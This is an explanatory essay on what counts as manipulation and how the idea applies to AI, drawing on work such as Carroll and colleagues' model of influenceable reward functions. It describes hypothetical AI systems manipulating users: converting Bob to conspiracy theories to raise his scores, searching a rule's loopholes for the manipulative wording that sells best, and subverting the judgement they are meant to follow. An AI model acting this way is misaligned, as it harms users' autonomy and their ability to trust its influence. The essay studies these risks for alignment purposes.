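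Trickery also fails to explain nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which needn't involve any false belief or misplaced feeling. Some philosophers therefore count pressure short of coercion as manipulation. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and King (1986), a doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if the patient refuses a medication. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms. For Kligman and Culver (1992), pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could expect a rational person to resist them, so this view also requires a standard of rationality. The pressure account explains the sleepless night well, since every further hour makes refusing more unpleasant, but it doesn't explain the drug example. It also needs some limit, because people who are paid to come to work lose money by staying at home, and Bezou-Vrakatseli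 and colleagues point out that we generally find salaries acceptable.

Most philosophers who write about pressure think it is only one form of manipulation. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would leave it unclear what the two have in common. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses an answer Noggle had proposed by 2020, that both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery causes a mistaken belief, desire or feeling. Manipulative pressure causes a mistaken choice, because it works only when people act against their own better judgement.

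When Mara gives in after her sleepless night, she makes a mistake if she still thinks she should refuse, and on the Mistake Account the buyer has then manipulated her. She makes no mistake if she has come to want sleep more than her bakery. Both descriptions fit her behaviour, so we can apply the Mistake Account only after deciding how to split that behaviour into wants and reasoning.

It also seems to leave out some emotional blackmail. Suppose Mara's cousin will sulk for a month unless she lends him the van, and she decides that refusing isn't worth it. Her decision is sensible, but most people would still say he manipulated her.

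### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks manipulators want a result and don't care whether their method shows the other person good reasons for it. Klenk first called this carelessness, then changed the word to indifference because a lot of manipulation involves careful planning. On this view, manipulators needn't want anyone to make a mistake. The fraudster who poses as someone's child in distress would presumably be just as happy with an honest method that brought in the same money.

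This account has the advantage of covering manipulation that nobody intended. Many companies use software that shows different versions of a web page to different visitors and automatically keeps the one that sells most. The winning version may well contain a trick that nobody at the company thought of, such as a hard-to-find cancellation button. The company didn't set out to mislead anyone, but it used a method that would pick a misleading page as readily as an informative one.

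The account also explains why we can't recognise manipulation from words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why the speaker says it. Mara's sister might bring up the bakery's debts at one in the morning because she thinks they matter to the decision, while the buyer might make the same remark at the same hour because it might get Mara to sell.

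However, if we apply Klenk's criterion literally, the doctor manipulates Mara, because doctors prescribe tablets for anxiety to reduce the anxiety and not to reveal reasons to the patient. The obvious way to avoid this result is to exempt influence that people ask for, but then whether the influence is manipulative depends on Mara's consent and not on the means the doctor uses.

Klenk also acknowledges that the account needs a description of what it takes to reveal reasons to someone, and that it might imply that AI systems which generate text are always manipulative, because they don't aim to reveal reasons. To test for indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if it had been trying to show this particular user the relevant reasons. Running that test on Mara requires knowing which facts would count as reasons for her, and therefore knowing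 something about what she wants.

### Four features of manipulation by AI

Definitions that rely on intention are hard to apply to software. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition for AI might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. Carroll and colleagues expect such incentives to cause much of the manipulation that AI systems learn, but an incentive alone doesn't make influence manipulative. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe about maths, and it would be useless without that incentive. Manipulation doesn't require an incentive either, because an untrained system that acts at random could very occasionally manipulate someone.

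On this definition, a system intends something if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. But without an intent requirement, a system that produced a manipulative message once, while trying things at random, would count as a manipulator.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. They may not know how it makes decisions, how its developers trained it or even that it exists, and it is unclear which of these matters. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert to some extent. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Mara's sleepless night seems to be a counterexample, because she knows what the buyer is doing and doesn't accept it, but the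 buyer neither uses force nor threatens her with it.

Harm is the feature that depends most on the person. On one definition, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it, so we can't tell whether the buyer harmed Mara until we know how much she values the bakery. Manipulation may not even require harm. Changing the default on organ donation forms greatly changes how many people register, largely because people don't bother to choose the other option. Some would call this benign manipulation, and others would say it harms people by bypassing their deliberation.

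Harm seems more controversial than the other three features, but those three aren't enough to define manipulation without it. The maths program could have all three. It has an incentive to influence students, it might plan how to do so, and few students know how it picks their exercises. If it teaches them well, we wouldn't want to call this manipulation, because the students end up better off.

### Nudges that nobody can avoid giving

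Default options are an example of what Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call nudges, which are subtle, non-coercive influences that someone introduces deliberately to help people make better choices. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90 per cent of people survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. The surgeon has to give at least one of these figures, and a surgeon who gives both still has to put one first.

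Sunstein concludes in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025) that objecting to nudging as such is pointless, although objecting to particular nudges can be reasonable. *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) adds that most nudges aren't manipulative but some are, and that a nudge is less objectionable when it has a legitimate aim and is fully open to public scrutiny.

The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against concluding that influence is innocent because some influence is unavoidable. In its example, Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. His bump is still wrong, even though some bumping was inevitable.

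This shows that a surgeon can manipulate patients by choosing a figure, but it doesn't show how to avoid doing so. Jones could stop aiming, but a surgeon who knows how patients react to both figures can't go back to choosing in ignorance. Tossing a coin would remove the intention, but half the patients would still hear the figure that made them more likely to agree. The surgeon could instead try to give each patient an accurate sense of the risk. That means deciding how much a 10 per cent chance of death should matter to a patient who dreads surgery, or to one who can't bear another year of pain.

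An AI that could predict how readers would respond to every possible wording would have the same problem with every sentence it wrote. We can excuse many of the notary's effects on Mara because the notary didn't foresee them, but the AI wouldn't have this excuse.

### Wants that change legitimately

Mara's signature is a single choice, but influence can also change people's values for years. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper by Nora Ammann, argues that people's values really do change, sometimes legitimately and sometimes not. AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones.

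For Ammann, whether a change in someone's values is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new values are good. It depends mainly on how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. In Ammann's examples, Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens to it for several weeks and comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it too. Both come to love jazz, but only Daniel's self-determination is intact. Finley starts to love jazz after a website keeps recommending videos about it. Ammann considers this case ambiguous, because Finley could have stopped watching but the recommendations may have made that harder.

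This account works well for the drug and the prescription, since Mara can stop taking her tablets if she doesn't like what they do to her. It applies less well to the threat and the lie, which needn't change her values.

But being able to stop isn't always necessary for a change to be legitimate. Becoming a parent changes what many people care about, and they can't call it off halfway, but this can happen without anyone manipulating them. Being able to stop isn't always sufficient either. Armstrong worried about an AI that could talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. Mara could leave such a conversation at any time, but a persuasive enough AI would make sure she didn't want to. To claim that she had lost control of the change, we would have to say that her wish to stay wasn't really her own. Ammann offers self-determination as a starting point and accepts that it doesn't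 settle every case.

### How the accounts sort the four pairs

The table shows which action in each pair would count as manipulation. It uses the strict reading of bypassed reason and combines Noggle's two accounts.

| Account | Threat or warning | Lie or summary | Sleepless night or long talk | Drug or prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassed reason | Neither | Neither | Neither, while she can still think | Both |
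| Hidden influence | Neither | The lie, and perhaps the summary | Neither | Only the drug |
| Trickery or mistake | Neither, if the threat is real | Only the lie | The sleepless night, if she signs against her better judgement | Only the drug |
| Pressure | Neither, since the threat is coercion | Neither | The sleepless night, and the talk if her sister won't let her go to bed | Neither |
| Indifference to reasons | Only the threat | Only the lie | Only the sleepless night | Both |
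| Disrespect for deliberation | Neither, since the threat is coercion | Neither, since the lie is deception | Only the sleepless night | Only the drug |
| Loss of self-determination | Neither | Neither | The sleepless night, if it changes her values and she can't end it | Only the drug |

An account of manipulation can leave out the threat, and even the lie, if we have separate rules against coercion and deception. Sunstein's account then gives the most satisfactory answers, but partly because they depend so much on how we apply the word "respect". Someone still has to judge that the sister respects Mara's capacity to deliberate at two in the morning and the buyer doesn't, and they will probably rely on what they know about the three people.

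### Vague borders and clear cases

Defenders of these accounts can accept most of the counterexamples. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but we can still tell that some men are bald and others aren't. Sunstein treats manipulation much like this. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, a sign warning of deer on the road is clearly not one, and a vivid presentation about a mortgage is somewhere in between. Cohen thinks there is only a scale of how closely influences resemble the standard examples of manipulation.

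Lawmakers can work with a concept like this. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) accepts that a general legal right against manipulation could be too vague and too broad, and suggests first banning the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money. Lawmakers can likewise ban putting drugs in people's drinks before philosophers agree on a definition of manipulation.

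This is a good reply as long as most cases are clear. It is much weaker when something searches the cases a rule allows for whatever works best. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to present an offer, of which 9,000 are honest and 1,000 are manipulative. A rule forbids 99 per cent of the manipulative ones and none of the honest ones, so ten manipulative ones are still allowed. A seller who picks a permitted presentation at random for each customer will manipulate about one customer in 900. An AI that tries them all and keeps the one that gets the most signatures will then manipulate every customer, if one of those ten gets more signatures than any honest presentation. The result would be the same if the rule allowed only one manipulative presentation and that one got the most signatures.

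The software that picks the best-selling web page already does a simple version of this. It keeps whichever page sells best, so it can get round the rule without understanding it or intending to.

The argument depends on manipulation working better than honesty. When a good explanation is the most effective way to persuade someone, the search would find that explanation. The argument also depends on the AI's goal, since an AI with nothing to gain from Mara's signature would have no reason to prefer the ten bad presentations.

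We could also forbid everything near the border, but that would rule out the notary's summary and the sister's long talk, which are some of the help Mara most needs. Courts usually deal with the problem by adding to their rules as new tricks come to light, much as the judges in Odorizzi's case drew up their list of suspicious circumstances. That works when a buyer tries something new on one seller at a time. An AI might use the same presentation on a million people before anyone complains, and if it is subtle enough, none of them may realise there is anything to complain about.

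## The view that the person's own verdict decides

We could ask Mara what she thinks of the influence instead of listing every trick a buyer or an AI might use. On this view, influence is legitimate if the person endorses it and manipulation if they reject it. We wouldn't have to infer what she wants from her behaviour, and nobody could impose their own idea of a good life on her. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) examines a similar test, under which a good nudge makes people better off in their own judgement.

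This test is easy to apply to people who already know what they want, such as drivers who need a clearer sign to the airport. It also works fairly well for people who want help with self-control. Sunstein distinguishes these cases from those in which people would be content with either of two outcomes, or in which the nudge itself creates the preference they later use to judge it. In those cases, two opposite nudges could both pass the test.

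Mara objects to the threat from the start, to the sleepless night as soon as she has slept, and to the lie when she finds out that she can't cancel. Her verdict on the drug depends on when we ask. Beforehand she would refuse it, but while it works she is calm and likes the buyer. If it never wears off, she may always be grateful to the buyer. So we have to decide which of her verdicts counts.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

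*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The model assumes that the AI knows exactly what every version of a person wants and how each of its actions would change the person, so any remaining difficulty doesn't come from having to infer wants from behaviour.

The model gives the person a cognitive state, θ, which covers everything about them at a moment that affects how they evaluate things, such as wants, beliefs and mood. When the AI takes action a in situation s, the situation changes to s′ and the person's cognitive state changes to θ′ with probability

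T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same person can score the same event differently at different times. They can also score events that would happen to them in another state, as when a sober person dreads something they would enjoy while drunk.

A policy for the AI is best according to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total score when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in some other state. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state that the person could reach. Somebody then has to choose which state's scores count, whereas in an unambiguous situation the AI can follow a policy that is best according to every reachable state.

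In their main example, an AI decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he is a believer the next day. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions like this:

| | Showing him conspiracy theories | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | -100 | 10 |
| Bob the believer | 100 | -100 |

No policy is best for both natural Bob and the believer. Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he has become a believer, while the believer wants to see it every day, even if he has stopped believing.

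Using a single reward function that treats Bob's state of mind as one more fact about the situation doesn't avoid the problem. We would still have to decide how that function scores a day that one Bob approves of and the other would be appalled by.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding. Four are mostly meant to limit the AI's reasons or freedom to change people, and the other four each specify whose judgment counts. The table shows their totals over ten days if Bob starts in his natural state.

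| Who judges | Show him the theories every day | Leave him alone | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each day | 800 | 100 | Converts him |
| Bob at the start | -1,000 | 100 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at the end | 1,000 | 100 | Converts him |
| A version of Bob that somebody picks | -1,000 for natural Bob, 1,000 for the believer | 100 for natural Bob, -1,000 for the believer | Depends on the version |

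### The self at each moment

Bob could judge each day as he lives it, since he is the one who experiences it. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. The first day of conspiracy theories scores -100, because natural Bob hates them, and each later day scores 100, because the converted Bob loves them. The total is 0 after two days, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, and 100 after three days, compared with 30. An AI that maximises this total and plans at least three days ahead will therefore convert him. Some systems that recommend videos or posts work in roughly this way, because their developers train them to maximise clicks over time, and a click reflects what the person likes at that moment.

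A defender of this approach could say that if becoming a believer is so terrible, natural Bob should give the first day a score of -1,000, which would be enough to stop the AI over ten days. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the believer could respond by raising his own scores, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop escalating. Adding up the scores also assumes that both Bobs use the same scale, and we have no obvious way to check that.

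### The initial self

If Bob's initial self is the judge, the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. But the same rule protects whatever beliefs Bob has when the AI arrives. If he already believes conspiracy theories, the AI keeps showing them to him. If he happens to stop believing them, it converts him back, regardless of what he now wants. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob again every year may not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will ask to remain one. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns at the outset what its user, Charlie, likes to hear. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot might keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

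An AI that serves the initial self can still have a reason to do things that change the person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it and score each further step at -10. An AI that serves the original Derek would still push him into poetry and keep him there. It doesn't aim to change what he wants, but it can't grant his original wish without making him someone who hates being a poet.

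The first Derek isn't obviously wrong. Plenty of people admire artists who gave up happiness for their work, and he knew he might be unhappy. But the AI would keep Derek writing however miserable he became, because the first Derek, the only person whose opinion counts, no longer exists to change his mind.

### The final self

People often understand their lives better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the last version of a person judge. But an AI that can change people can then choose who judges it. For example, if an AI spends one day with Bob and converts him, he will look back as a believer and give that day 100 points. If it had left him alone, he would have given the day only 10.

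Derek's case is stranger, because an AI that wants his approval at the end pushes him to write until the last step and then lets him stop. When he looks back, he once again dreams of being a poet, so he is delighted to have been one.

The problem also affects nudges that nobody designed to deceive. In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2023), the philosopher Pettigrew discusses nudges that lead people into experiences that change their values. Afterwards, these people may call the nudge legitimate only because of that change. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes describes the extreme case, in which a brainwashed person is by definition happy about the brainwashing. He concludes that people should ideally judge influence before it happens.

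Carroll and colleagues describe a proposal by Pettigrew to require the person's approval both before and after a change. This gives the right answers for Mara's drug, which she would have refused, and for her prescription, which she asked for and is glad of. It also stops the AI from converting Bob. But it rules out help that people resist at first and are grateful for later, such as a family's efforts to get someone to stop drinking.

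### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, Diana rates a nudge at -100 and being left alone at 10. After a nudge she is full of energy, and she then rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at -100. She wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired, although she knows she won't like it then.

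Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, but many people who would stop the AI from converting Bob would let it nudge Diana. They trust Bob's judgment from before the influence and Diana's from after it. Carroll and colleagues note that nudging Diana might still be paternalistic. But if we want different answers for the two, we need a rule that depends on more than the scores and how they change.

This includes rules that compromise between selves. Pettigrew had earlier proposed that people facing such choices should take a weighted average of what their different selves want. With Bob's scores, the AI should leave him alone if natural Bob's opinion gets more than about 65 per cent of the weight, and otherwise convert him. The same threshold applies to tired Diana, so to treat the two cases differently, we would need a reason outside the scores to give her less weight than natural Bob. Carroll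 and colleagues also wonder how we could separate the weight Bob gives to his future selves from what he wants now. His horror of becoming a happy believer already seems to reflect how much he thinks that believer's happiness should count.

One could object that the model leaves out the important fact that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. Carroll and colleagues accept that more information could tell the two cases apart, but they doubt that anybody could collect everything that matters. A social media system influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and the relevant facts differ for each.

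The objection also contradicts the view it is meant to defend. If we let natural Bob judge because conspiracy theories are false, and energetic Diana judge because exercise is healthy, then our own opinions about truth and health settle the matter, since we used them to choose which version of each person to trust.

### What people would want if they knew more

Perhaps we could pick a judge without relying on our own opinions by asking what people would want at their best. At her best, Mara has slept, knows that the contract has no cancellation clause, and hasn't had her drink spiked.

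In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. To help, we imagine what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was, and give him that.

Yudkowsky takes the idea much further with coherent extrapolated volition, which is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he is acting out of hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include the murder, even though Fred has decided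 on it.

Yudkowsky proposed this as a starting point for a superintelligent AI, which would look for wishes that humanity's extrapolated selves share. Byrnes considers a version for manipulation, in which an AI manipulates people if it pushes them away from what they would conclude after unlimited reflection in good circumstances, and counsels them if it pushes them towards that conclusion.

This handles most of Mara's story well. The lie, the sleepless night and the drug move her away from what she would conclude with good information and a clear head, while the notary and her sister probably move her towards it. The threat is an exception, because even a well-informed and clear-headed Mara might sign to protect her brother. We would need a separate rule against coercion, as we did with several of the definitions based on means.

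It is hard to say how Mara should reflect. We can't require that nobody manipulates her while she does it, because manipulation is what we are trying to define. We also can't require that her real values stay the same, because we are using the reflection to find out what they are. Giving her all the facts helps with mistakes like Fred's, but it doesn't settle how much a family business matters compared with an easier life. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* (Hausman, 2022) makes a related objection to the economists' version of this idea, which judges nudges by people's "purified" preferences, meaning the preferences they would have without errors of reasoning. It argues that there may be nothing definite to purify, because behavioural economists have found that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

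The conclusion someone reaches by reflecting may also depend on the order in which they consider things, since people can talk themselves into an opinion by explaining it, as some seem to have done in the Swedish experiments. If Mara spends a month explaining why the bakery matters and then a month explaining why freedom does, she may reach a different conclusion than if she had started with freedom. Either way, she would know the same facts by the end and might be confident that she had reflected properly.

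Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* calls it "spread" when someone's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable. It accepts that different reasonable ways of starting the process might lead to different results, though they might also all lead to essentially the same one. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes combining humanity's many possible end points of reflection and looking for what has the most coherent support among them.

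Even if reflection led to a single end point, the person who reached it could be very different from the person who started. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a huge random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. If learning enough turned the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it isn't clear why the computer scientist should decide what is good for the hunter-gatherer. Byrnes asks whether a person who reflected forever might go mad.

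The idea is still useful despite these objections, because many different ways of reflecting may agree on some cases. It is hard to imagine a careful version of Mara who is glad that the buyer drugged her, though this is the kind of case where we least need a test. The different ways of reflecting are most likely to disagree about changes like the one in her long talk with her sister, after which she understands the accounts better and cares less about the bakery. Versions of her would disagree about whether that change was growing up or a loss.

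Yudkowsky suggests trusting distant versions of ourselves more when they forbid something than when they recommend it. Suppose our future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now. By the same reasoning, an AI could refuse to drug Mara because a wiser Mara would object, but it shouldn't talk her into selling on the grounds that a wiser Mara would supposedly approve.

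Yudkowsky is even stricter about people overruling each other. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He doesn't apply this rule to an extremely powerful AI, since obeying a dangerous wish could be as bad as murder. But if an AI overrules Mara because it predicts that a wiser Mara would agree, it can't show her that wiser self, and she may have no way to prove the prediction wrong.

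### Agreeing in advance

Mara could also settle the question by agreeing to the influence beforehand. Someone who is afraid of dogs may ask a therapist to change how she feels about them. The therapist then deliberately changes what the patient fears and wants, but few people would call this manipulation.

Her request expresses a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences or how they may change. Meta-preferences may also explain why Bob and Diana seem so different, since we probably imagine that Diana hired the trainer and told it to ignore her excuses, while Bob never asked anyone to change his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such preferences only indirectly, because its reward functions score events and not changes from one reward function to another. Armstrong has proposed using meta-preferences to help combine everything a person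 wants into a single reward function.

However, a meta-preference can change like any other preference. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. She may be giving in to the weakness she was guarding against, or she may have decided on reflection that she would rather enjoy her meals. If the assistant always follows her first instruction, she can never change her mind, but if it always follows her latest one, the first was pointless.

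People usually deal with this by making smaller commitments. Alice could ask the assistant to wait a day before ordering fast food, or to obey her only if she repeats the request after breakfast. These arrangements give a brief urge time to fade without binding her forever. They work less well against an AI that can make a lasting change to her mind, because she will still want fast food tomorrow.

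The buyer could also manipulate Mara into consenting. If he flatters her until she agrees to take something to help her relax, we have to ask whether her agreement was legitimate before we can use it to excuse the drug. In ordinary therapy we can usually accept the patient's consent without looking further back, because patients seek help before they meet the therapist. But an AI that talks to someone every day may have influenced their consent long before it asks for it.

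### Choices that change the chooser

Even honest consent is harder to interpret when people can't know what they are agreeing to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that teach people what something is like when nothing else could, and that also change things like their core preferences and life goals. Examples include falling in love for the first time, fighting in a war, having a first child and gaining sight after a lifetime of blindness.

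L. A. Paul, who introduced this idea, doesn't think such choices have to be irrational. Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's narrower claim that people who have never had a child can't make an informed, rational decision about having one by imagining what it would be like to have their child and judging how much they would value it. Rushton adds that avoiding such experiences changes people too. Someone who decides in their early twenties never to risk one will be a different person in middle age as a result.

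Paul, in *Whose Preferences?* (2020), applies the argument to dementia. Mrs Black writes in advance that she doesn't want life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her friends and family. She later develops dementia and can't recognise them, but she is happy and wants the treatment. Paul argues that no higher-order preference can resolve this conflict, and that there is no fact about what Mrs Black prefers apart from what she preferred before and what she prefers now. Her family shouldn't assume that the document records what she really wants.

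Mrs Black may have written the document precisely because she wanted her earlier self to decide. That meta-preference may well have been firm, but if she now wants her present wishes to count, her meta-preferences conflict too. Her family can still follow the document out of respect for the person who wrote it, but they can't say that they are only carrying out what she wants.

Nobody intends the changes that dementia makes to Mrs Black, but the difficulty for a theory of manipulation is greater when someone else steers the choice. Suppose a couple can't decide whether to have a child. They might love the child and be grateful to the parents who talked them into it, or love their freedom and be equally grateful to the friends who talked them out of it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that people's own judgement doesn't give a unique answer for such choices,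 because they might be happy either way. They suggest that comparing how well people's lives go might settle the matter, although it is doubtful whether we can compare such different lives. This comparison would also use a standard other than the couple's verdict.

Doctors meet this problem often. In *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) argue that informed consent can't properly guide such decisions, which patients make together with clinicians who have more power and expertise. If psilocybin does change some people's outlook for months, a patient considering it can read about the change but can't judge it from the outlook the drug might give them.

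Consent still has value. Most people would see a large difference between a clinic that gives psilocybin to a willing patient and one that secretly puts it in a patient's tea, even if both patients end up equally changed and equally pleased. Patients have some control over what happens if they consent to a known method, have reason to trust the person offering it, and can ask questions and stop between sessions. But their consent can't show that they will end up with values they would have chosen beforehand.

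### Helping friends without a theory

Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other all the time without a theory of which self should judge. Even when it is unclear what would help, they mostly act in ways that others find acceptable. Similarly, countries hold elections even though economists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences satisfies every reasonable condition. An AI might not need to find the best policy for Derek if it can find one that he and most other people could accept.

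This is the best reply to the puzzles about Bob, Diana and Derek. A good friend of Derek's might encourage him to write for a year, then notice that he is miserable and suggest a break. The friend takes both the first Derek's ambition and the second Derek's unhappiness seriously without calculating how much each should count. Derek can argue, ignore the advice or stop taking the friend's calls.

But friends may be safe partly because they aren't very good at changing each other. Byrnes thinks that people who learn how to shape what others want mostly take full advantage of it, and call it counsel, inspiration or leadership. Derek's friend has one evening a week and a rough idea of what might persuade him, whereas an AI could talk to him every day and predict which remark would work.

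Developers could try to teach an AI the judgement that good friends use. Byrnes worries that an AI with goals of its own could then change the judgement it is supposed to follow. If Bob starts out finding conspiracy theories repulsive, he and his friends might still approve of every step as the AI shows him a documentary about a real cover-up, waits until he enjoys such documentaries, and then shows him something slightly less true.

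## The view that an AI should have no stake in what people come to want

The AI leads Bob towards conspiracy theories, one documentary at a time, because he gives higher scores once he believes them. If it gained nothing by converting him, we might not have to decide whether Bob before or after the change should judge it, or list everything that counts as manipulation. Some AI researchers therefore leave bad influence undefined and try to remove the AI's reason to steer people at all, much as we pay judges the same salary whichever side wins so that they have no stake in the outcome.

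In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) argue that specifying which preferences people ought to have would be an unenviable job. They would rather give an AI no systematic incentive to change people's preferences than an incentive to produce the right ones.

### The inaction baseline

Before we can remove an AI's reason to influence people, we have to say what counts as influence. Carroll and colleagues measure it from an inaction baseline, which is how the person would have changed if the AI had done nothing. In their model, each cognitive state θ has its own reward function. If π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing, then a policy π influences the person when

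P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An AI influences a person if the person is likely to pass through different cognitive states with the AI acting than without it. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that is best by that objective influences them, so there is no incentive if even one of the best policies lets the person develop as they would have anyway.

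The baseline allows for ordinary change, since Mara will get older, read the news and argue with her cousin whether or not she has an AI.

For some systems it is hard to say what doing nothing would be. A video site that did nothing might show a blank page, or the newest videos first, or whatever a rival site would have shown. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice, and think designers should be most careful where defining it is hardest. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, doubt that any system people interact with can be neutral. They would rather govern an AI's influence, for example by keeping changes in people's preferences within bounds and making sure people endorse them on reflection.

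### Four ways to limit influence

The previous section covered four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The other four use the inaction baseline or restrict how the AI plans:

- **Natural change:** score each step by the reward function the person would have had by then if the AI had done nothing.
- **No departure:** maximise the person's scores as they live each day, but only with policies that leave the course of their cognitive states exactly as it would have been.
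- **One step ahead:** maximise the person's score for the present step and ignore everything later.
- **Every version gains:** act only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about scores the result at least as high as doing nothing.

We can try these on Bob, who returns to his natural state within a day if the AI leaves him alone, and on a viewer of a video site. The viewer is based on an example from Carroll and colleagues, with invented numbers. The AI can leave a video's title plain or exaggerate it. A viewer who trusts the site scores a plain title 2 and an exaggerated one 3. After one exaggerated title, the viewer permanently stops trusting the site and scores plain titles 1 and exaggerated ones 0.

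| Objective | Bob, if he starts in his natural state | Bob, if he starts as a believer | The trusting viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural change | Leaves him alone | Shows him conspiracy theories on the first day, then stops | Exaggerates every title |
| No departure | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Keeps the titles plain |
| One step ahead | Leaves him alone | Shows him conspiracy theories every day | Exaggerates the first title |
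| Every version gains | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Keeps the titles plain |

All four protect natural Bob. They also all leave Diana on the couch, because her scores are the same as his.

The natural change objective does better than letting Bob's initial self judge. If he arrives as a believer, his believing self scores only the first day, and the Bob he would have become without the AI scores the rest. But the AI can still have a reason to steer people. Left alone, Derek would keep dreaming of poetry, so the Derek who still has that dream scores every step, and the AI pushes him into a life he hates. The viewer gets exaggerated titles every day because a viewer who still trusted the site would have liked them. The objective also gives the AI no reason to help people improve in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. If Charlie would never have questioned his unhealthy ways of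 thinking, his chatbot has no reason to help him question them.

The no-departure rule prevents influence by definition. An AI that follows it could find Mara a cheaper flour supplier, but on a strict reading it couldn't tell her that the contract has no cancellation clause, because a cognitive state includes beliefs. A tutor or a therapist could hardly work under this rule. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues tried, it allowed only inaction.

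The last objective is meant to allow influence that is clearly good. Suppose Mara would like bookkeeping lessons and would be glad of them afterwards. If every other version of her agrees, the AI may teach her. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI must choose one that can't be improved for one version of her without making things worse for another.

This rule gives every version of Mara a veto, even versions that nobody wants her to become. If the AI could talk her into believing that accountancy is wicked, the Mara who believed this would block the lessons, even if the AI did not intend to create that version of her. So the better an AI is at changing people, the less this rule is likely to let it do. When the versions disagree as much as the two Bobs do, the rule permits only inaction. Carroll and colleagues suggest that in such a case we might ask whether to build the system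 at all.

### How far ahead the AI plans

Having an AI plan only one step ahead seems like the simplest way to remove its stake in the future, but researchers have disagreed about whether this works. Some recommended short-sighted systems to avoid manipulation, while others thought that planning further ahead could remove some of the incentive to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues show how both views can be right.

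A short-sighted AI can't learn a kind of influence that takes longer than it plans for. If persuading Bob takes a month, the benefit comes too late to count for an AI that plans a week ahead. Even when the AI could influence someone quickly, doing so may not raise its total score within the time it considers, for example if it adds up Bob's daily scores but looks only two days ahead.

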